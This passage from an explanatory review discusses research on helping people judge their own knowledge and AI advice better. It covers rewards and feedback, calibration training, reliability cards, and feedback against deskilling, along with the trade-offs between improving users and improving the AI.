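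The third experiment suggests that people can become much better at spotting an AI's errors when they are given rewards and feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They followed 92% of the AI's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones, compared with 88% and 80% for participants without rewards or feedback. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured as d′, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the other group. A general loss of trust would not explain this difference, because it would also have made them reject more right answers.

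But the same participants became much better at solving puzzles without AI, getting 64% right compared with 42% in the other group. They may have learned to distrust the first answer that came to mind, which was also the wrong answer the AI offered. The experiment combined rewards with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Its seven puzzles also had similar traps, which made them unusually easy to learn from. The woman asking about ibuprofen wouldn't be told whether the chatbot's answer was right, and its next mistake might be nothing like its last.

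## Whether people can be helped to judge themselves and an AI better

Chatbot users rarely get the rewards and feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong advice, so researchers have looked for other kinds of help.

Help can aim to improve people's judgment of themselves, their judgment of the AI, or their final answers. Improving the first two often doesn't improve the third. Suppose someone can answer 60% of a set of questions correctly alone but believes they can answer 75%. Their AI is right 80% of the time, but they believe it is right 95% of the time. They copy the AI and score 80%. If a lesson corrected both beliefs, they would still copy the AI, because 80% is better than 60%, and their score would stay the same. The lesson might still be useful, since someone who knows that one in five of the AI's answers is wrong may call a pharmacist before acting on its answer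 about a medication.

If the AI were right only 70% of the time and the person knew this, they would prefer their own answers and score 60%. Correcting their opinion of themselves would then raise their score to 70%. So better judgment improves answers only when it changes a decision and a better option is available. Answers can also improve while judgment stays the same, for example when a company releases a more accurate model. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reviews evidence that using AI can affect people's competence, reliance and metacognition in different ways.

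### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to help people judge themselves better. In its first study, 94 participants guessed from short profiles whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final decision. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped each participant's answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. Participants with larger gaps made more wrong decisions both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

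Ma and colleagues call these two kinds of mistake under-reliance and over-reliance, but differences in people's own accuracy could explain both correlations. Someone who answers wrongly without ever looking at the AI counts as over-relying whenever the AI is wrong too. Less accurate people will therefore tend to score badly on both measures, and their confidence is also more likely to exceed their accuracy.

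The second study removed the AI and compared three ways of improving calibration. One group had to say which features of a profile counted against their prediction and why it might be wrong. Another group could bet coins on their answers. After each prediction, a third group learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and they later saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. Arguing the opposite case and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found arguing the opposite case demanding and liked it less.

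The betting rules may explain why betting didn't do the same. A correct answer won the number of coins staked and a wrong one lost it, so someone who staked b coins with a probability p of being right could expect to gain:

expected gain = b(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so the bets gave people no financial reason to distinguish between being 55% and 95% sure of an answer. To win the most coins on average, they should bet the maximum in both cases.

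In the third study, the advice again came from an AI. People who received help calibrating their confidence rejected correct advice less often and performed better than those who didn't, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. This is roughly what one would expect if the help mainly reduced overconfidence. People who are less sure of themselves take more advice, which improves their performance when the AI is usually right, but to resist wrong advice they also have to know which of their own answers to keep.

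### Training metacognitive sensitivity

Knowing which answers to keep takes metacognitive sensitivity, which is harder to teach than calibration. In the quiz example, Ben was perfectly calibrated but had no sensitivity.

Some evidence suggests that training can improve people's metacognitive ability, not only their overall confidence. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, people judged the brightness of images and received feedback on their confidence ratings. A control group did the same tasks with matched incentives but received feedback on their answers. Only the first group's metacognitive ability improved, and neither group became more accurate at the task. After the feedback ended, the trained group's calibration scores had also improved on a recognition-memory task they hadn't practised.

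This fits with *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, which found that metacognitive efficiency is partly shared between tasks. However, the evidence that training carried over comes from calibration scores, which people can improve by learning how confident to be in general. It is hard to find good evidence that such gains last for months or help people use advice.

### Cards, contrasting replies, pauses and reflection

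Chatbots usually come with a warning that they can make mistakes, but the warning doesn't identify which answers are likely to be wrong. *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) looks for more useful interventions. It classifies 30 of those suggested by eleven experts according to when they act, whose competence they concern (the user's or the AI's), and who or what supplies the evidence.

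An experiment then tested four of these ideas with 917 people, who solved 12 planning and organising problems. One group used a plain AI assistant. Each of the other groups used an assistant with one addition: a card about its reliability on each task, contrasting replies, points at which to pause, or time to reflect after each problem.

Reliability cards and contrasting replies reduced people's overconfidence and made their estimates of their performance more accurate. Both also improved how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones across all problems combined. But the experiment didn't establish that this ability improved on average within single problems, or that task performance improved.

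A made-up example shows how all of this could happen at once. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of simple scheduling problems and 50% of complicated ones, and that everyone copies its answers and feels 85% sure every time. With equal numbers of each kind, they score 70%. They then read a card listing the two success rates and adjust their confidence on each kind of problem to match. Their overconfidence disappears. Across all the problems, their metacognitive sensitivity, measured as an area under the curve, rises from 0.50 to 0.74. Yet on any one problem, people who received a wrong answer are as confident as people who received a right one, and everyone still scores 70%.

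Contrasting replies could have a similar effect. If an assistant offers two incompatible schedules, at least one must be wrong, so people have good reason to be less confident, though they may still not know which to choose. Cards and contrasting replies also give people new evidence, which a pause does not. This may be why Welsch reports the gains in monitoring for those two methods.

With roughly 180 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a large improvement in performance but could have missed a small one. The problems may also have given people little chance to act on their doubts.

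### Feedback on how people use an assistant

Sometimes people need to do well without the AI, for example in an exam. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback could stop people from handing an AI work they needed to practise. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most could use an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if asked.

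After each practice problem, some participants received a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. A chart showed where the work fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message didn't tell people how much help to ask for next time.

Others received a reward scheme instead. They earned 10 points for a correct answer if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. Another group received both the feedback and the reward scheme, and a control group had no AI.

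| Practice condition | Problems on which people requested the complete answer | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward scheme | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51), a gain of about five percentage points in raw test scores. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. Both passed one-sided tests planned in advance, but their 95% intervals (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) just include 1, which would mean no effect.

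Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of requesting complete answers. People with feedback were about as likely as those with the AI alone to use the assistant at least once (67% vs. 69%) and to request at least one complete answer (38% vs. 39%). But after requesting one, people with feedback requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. The reward scheme mostly made people use the assistant less, but had no detectable effect on complete-answer requests or test scores.

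People who requested complete answers more often did much worse on the test, but weaker students probably request more answers and would have done worse anyway. Access to the AI alone didn't significantly lower test scores, so there may have been little harm for feedback to prevent. People who received feedback did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

Maier and colleagues call the messages metacognitive feedback, but they found no significant differences between conditions in how accurately people predicted their test scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The second result is weak evidence because it is based on only six answers per person.

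Still, the feedback may have changed people's behaviour without improving their judgment. A chart labelled "Mostly the assistant" could make people feel that they should do more of the work. If so, the messages improved control rather than monitoring, which is still useful if people learn more about fractions. But the assistant gave correct numbers throughout its final checks before the study, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether feedback would help people catch an AI's mistakes. The test also came straight after practice, so we can't tell from it whether the gain lasted.

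### Improving the user or improving the AI

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes two broad strategies. Designers can support people's metacognition, or they can build AI that demands less of it.

The main advantage of improving users' monitoring is that they can apply the skill to other informants. Someone who knows which of their beliefs about medicines are shaky can use that knowledge with a friend, a pharmacist or a future chatbot, without depending on an AI company to warn them. People can also learn from experience how much to rely on an informant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received feedback adjusted their reliance to how helpful an assistant had been, even in open-ended conversations where it tried to persuade them.

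That adjustment had to be large because reliance was high from the start (83% in one experiment). It fell to a level not significantly above chance, 21%, only when people were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the assistant was consistently unhelpful. So people's confidence in their own answer seems to offer some protection against a bad informant, but they also need feedback.

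General lessons about AI can make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. The University of Warwick summarises an experiment in which Estonian high-school students read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The text didn't significantly reduce their reliance on wrong recommendations, but it made them reject more correct ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three interventions for people taking advice from a language model and found that they reduced over-reliance, but generally reduced useful reliance too. Participants also reported a larger increase in confidence when they had chosen wrongly whether to rely on the AI than when they had chosen correctly.

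Prompts that ask people to reflect may also lose their effect. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) raises, as questions for research, the plausible concerns that users may learn to click through the prompts without thinking, or come to depend on them instead of developing their own habits. The Weizenbaum Institute, which is planning experiments on simple metacognitive techniques for the general public, says it is unclear whether such techniques change how people use AI in practice.

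Making the AI easier to monitor can help people who know too little to spot a mistake themselves. Someone who has never heard of drug interactions can't find that error in a fluent answer, but a warning attached to the answer could help. Such a warning would also reach every user, and none would need training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that companies and policymakers tell people to check AI's work but give them almost no means of doing so, and argue that developers should provide them. They focus on AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that long tasks give users fewer chances to step in, so what they ask for at the start and how they check the result matter more.

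Better information about the AI isn't enough either. Zonca and colleagues' participants used advice only slightly better after seeing exact figures for each adviser's abilities. However, informative confidence ratings on single answers did help people in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The information may have to be about the particular answer and simple enough to act on.

The two strategies can also conflict. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer when too numerous. They first practised with the right answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally worked alone. The AI was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated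 and often close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts.

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated when working alone. Its calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other groups' errors barely changed. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, with no detectable difference between them. The better-calibrated group also showed no clear advantage in telling blasts from other cells, so its members had probably learned mainly to avoid extreme probabilities.

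That was a useful lesson for people who were right only about 70% of the time. A 94% accurate AI should often report near certainty, but a novice who imitates that certainty will be overconfident. A single confidence rating therefore can't always both describe the AI accurately and set a good example for the user. A chatbot might avoid this conflict by reporting its own confidence accurately and giving separate feedback on the user's. The experiment tested how well people judged cells without the AI's help, not whether the cautious display would help them decide when to follow the AI.

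People who need a single answer right away seem more likely to benefit from a reliable warning about that answer than from training in judging what they know. Training makes more sense for people who will later have to work alone or use many informants that come without warnings. For both approaches, the evidence for better final decisions is weaker than the evidence for better-calibrated confidence.
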